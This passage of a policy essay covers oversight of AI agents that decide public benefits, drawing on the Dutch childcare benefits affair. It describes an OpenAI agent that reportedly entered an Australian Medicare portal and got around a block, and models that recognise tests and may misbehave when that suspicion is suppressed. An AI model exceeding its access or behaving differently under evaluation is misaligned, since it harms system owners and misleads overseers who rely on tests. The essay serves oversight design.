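Monitoring also misses errors that cancel out. If the agent wrongly refuses 100 people and wrongly pays 100 others, the refusal rate stays at 40%, and only someone who reads the files will notice. The agency therefore needs both monitoring and monthly samples of the files.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

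The Dutch government pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks it later, so a parent who made a mistake may have to repay many months of it. Between 2005 and 2019 the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say a self-learning system accused some 35,000 families and treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Official inquiries attribute less to the software. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits department ran a risk model each month before making payments. The model scored each application from 0 to 1 by comparing it with earlier correct and incorrect ones on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why the model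 had picked them, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

The indicator that the authority judged discriminatory recorded only whether an applicant was Dutch, so dual nationality did not affect the score. But staff looking for organised fraud ran their own searches by nationality, and in two investigations they requested data on every applicant with a particular nationality.

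The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit and the rest for housing benefit. Staff made every decision. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits department, Dienst Toeslagen, found that they reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of these cases. About 5,500 of the people selected have since been officially recognised as victims, a minority of the tens of thousands of victims.

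The department compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 that staff had checked for other reasons. It found no sign that staff treated the first group more harshly. This is limited reassurance, because one of the two comparison groups proved unsuitable and nobody examined whether the decisions were right. When childcare applicants did not fully answer a request for documents, the law required staff to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before stopping the benefit. The study found that staff sent reminders to only 71 of 221 such applicants in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. In some procedures, staff stopped the benefit and sent the reminder at the same time.

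The law made such treatment ruinous because it had no hardship clause and officials applied it as all or nothing. A small gap in a parent's paperwork could cost her the whole allowance. The parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service concluded in *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. It also found that the administrative courts knew about the devastating results and ignored them, and that parliament had passed poor laws and then failed to fix them.

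Warnings came years before the scheme ended. In 2017 the national ombudsman called the department's approach disproportionately harsh. In April that year the data protection authority received a tip-off about nationality. The tax authority replied in July that it did not use nationality to select applicants for checks, and the head of the benefits department did not correct this until April 2019. Presenting an earlier parliamentary inquiry, van Dam said that ministers and senior officials had had several chances to prevent, reduce or repair the harm (*Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, 2020).

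The regulator published its findings 39 months after the tip-off. Sixteen months later, its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines of €2.75 million. The department had already dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because it no longer improved the model's predictions.

The *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), from the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, concluded that the mechanisms of the rule of law did "eventually" work. For many families that was too late. Courts had removed 3,104 children from affected families, and by early 2024 children had returned home in only 23 cases among the 722 families who had asked for help, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). These figures do not show how many removals the benefit debts caused.

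### An intrusion that took 84 days to report

Reviewers may also lose time when a company knows about a problem but has not told anyone. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, without authorisation. This was an intrusion rather than a delegated decision, because the Australian government had not asked the agent to do anything. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model by having it research medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when the agent was blocked from some information on the portal, it found a way around the block. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

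OpenAI learned of the entry in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the entry happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It emailed a public address, and staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, at least 29 days before the company told the government.

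OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach, and that it had since learned to report with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and investigating why its own systems failed to detect this one, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

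Government agencies can be slow to report too. Auditors found that between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

If the hardship-payment agent's vendor took as long to report a fault, the agent would decide about 28,000 applications in the meantime and get 560 wrong. A contract could require the vendor to report any suspected fault within three days, but that would prevent only about 170 of the 560 errors, because most would occur before the vendor noticed anything. To prevent the rest, the agency would need to do its own monitoring.

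### Systems that behave differently in a test

Even a fast review fails if it measures the wrong error rate. An auditor may send the agent invented applications or re-run old files on a disconnected copy, but the agent may not treat these like real cases. Invented applicants may have unusually tidy papers, and the copy may get instant replies from registers that are slow in real use. A model can learn during training to respond differently to such cues, even if nobody intended it to. If the agent decides 10,000 cases a month and gets 2% of real cases wrong but only 0.5% of the auditor's test cases, she will expect 50 wrong decisions a month when there are 200.

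Developers have reported that models often recognise tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model's responses expressed suspicion of a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of that suspicion, it misbehaved more often in some tests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the outside tester Apollo Research saw so many such remarks that it thought its tests could reveal little about the model's alignment without substantial further work. Both sets of tests looked for misconduct such as deception, so they don't show how often a benefits agent would decide a test case differently from a real one.

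A random sample of past decisions largely avoids the problem, because the agent made those decisions during ordinary work, before anyone chose the files. The auditor can also use the sample to check her test copy of the agent. If the agent originally refused 40% of the files but the copy refuses only 30% when given the same unchanged files, she has reason to distrust her other tests.

She must also test the version the agency uses. The agent in the Medicare case was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so tests of a public model might not have predicted what the agent did.

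### Limiting the damage before review arrives

A government can limit how much harm an agent does between reviews without saying which applicants it should pay.

**Volume and spending caps.** If the hardship-payment agent may decide only 2,500 applications a month, a 2% fault produces 1,050 wrong decisions in 21 months, instead of 4,200 without the cap. But about 17 caseworkers must decide the other 7,500 applications each month. A spending cap costs less to run. The agent pays out about €133,000 on an average day, so a daily cap of €200,000 would stop it on the first day if a fault made it pay everyone €1,000. The spending cap wouldn't catch wrongful refusals, because they don't increase spending.

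The agency could release the agent in stages, giving it 500 applications a month for two months and 2,000 a month for the next two, and moving to full volume only after reviewers have read the results. A fault affecting 2% of applicants would then reach 100 people in four months instead of 800. Small trials can easily miss rare faults, though. A fault affecting one applicant in 1,000 would reach only about five people in those four months. Model updates also need to be released in stages. The Dutch benefits department has adopted part of this approach. In late 2024 it was running a second pilot of a new selection model for housing benefit before putting it into regular use.

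A delay before irreversible acts would give people time to review them. An AI agent that handles benefit claims could pay at once but hold each refusal for seven days, while the applicant sees the reason and can send more evidence. An agency that reclaims money could wait until a person has spoken to the debtor. Dutch law already required a wait before staff stopped a benefit, but staff skipped it, so the payment software should enforce the wait. Delay harms someone who has no food, so urgent cases need a caseworker the same day.

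A rule could automatically suspend the agent whenever reviewers find too many bad decisions in the monthly sample of 300. For example, a government that tolerates a 1% error rate, or about three bad decisions per sample on average, could set the trigger at eight.

| True error rate | Chance that a monthly sample triggers suspension |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1% |
| 2% | About 25% |
| 4% | About 91% |

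This rule would catch a serious fault quickly, but a 2% fault would last four months on average before triggering it. A lower threshold would catch smaller faults sooner but would also suspend a sound system more often.

**Compensation.** A duty to compensate people gives the agency a reason to find faults early and repairs some of the harm. If all 4,200 wrong decisions were refusals of the average payment of about €667, the agency would owe €2.8 million, plus any compensation for late fees or lost homes. But governments may not deliver the compensation they promise. The Dutch government promised in 2020 to repair the damage to parents, and an official committee concluded in *Minder beloven, meer doen* that it was not doing enough to keep that promise.

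### Whether these limits are directives by another name

A sceptic could say that spending caps and suspensions bring back the orders that review was supposed to replace. A government that caps spending has decided that some people will wait. A suspension can also decide individual cases if nobody takes over the work.

Limits on how many decisions an agent makes, how fast it makes them and when it must stop are binding. A spending cap, for example, works much like a monthly budget, which is a directive about the total. But these limits don't determine whether a pensioner or a family gets the last €400, unless the agency refuses every application that exceeds a cap or arrives during a suspension. To keep the limits from deciding individual cases, the agency must send those applications to someone who can still pay or refuse.

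A reviewer could also abuse a suspension rule. If she counts the agent's contested choices as errors, she can keep suspending it until the agency adopts her preferences. Only breaches of hard limits and indefensible decisions should count towards suspension, and a second reviewer should confirm each one.

### Decisions to keep with people

An agency should not delegate a decision if a mistake could cause irreversible harm before even the fastest practical review could correct it. This rules out letting an AI system decide whether to remove a child from their family, detain or deport someone, or cut off a person's only income. It also rules out letting the system accuse a parent of fraud, because the accusation can lead to debts and further penalties long before a court hears the case.

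The same reasoning can justify delegating some decisions within a scheme but not others. The hardship-payment agent could safely ask for documents, extend deadlines and make small payments, since a wrong payment of €400 costs the public only €400. It should not refuse an applicant who faces eviction this week or whose heating is off. If 500 of the month's 4,000 refusals are of this kind and a caseworker needs 20 minutes to decide each one, the work would take little more than one full-time post.

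A decision kept with people can still be a bad one, as the Dutch affair shows. The caseworker who takes over the urgent refusals needs the time to read each file and the authority to pay.
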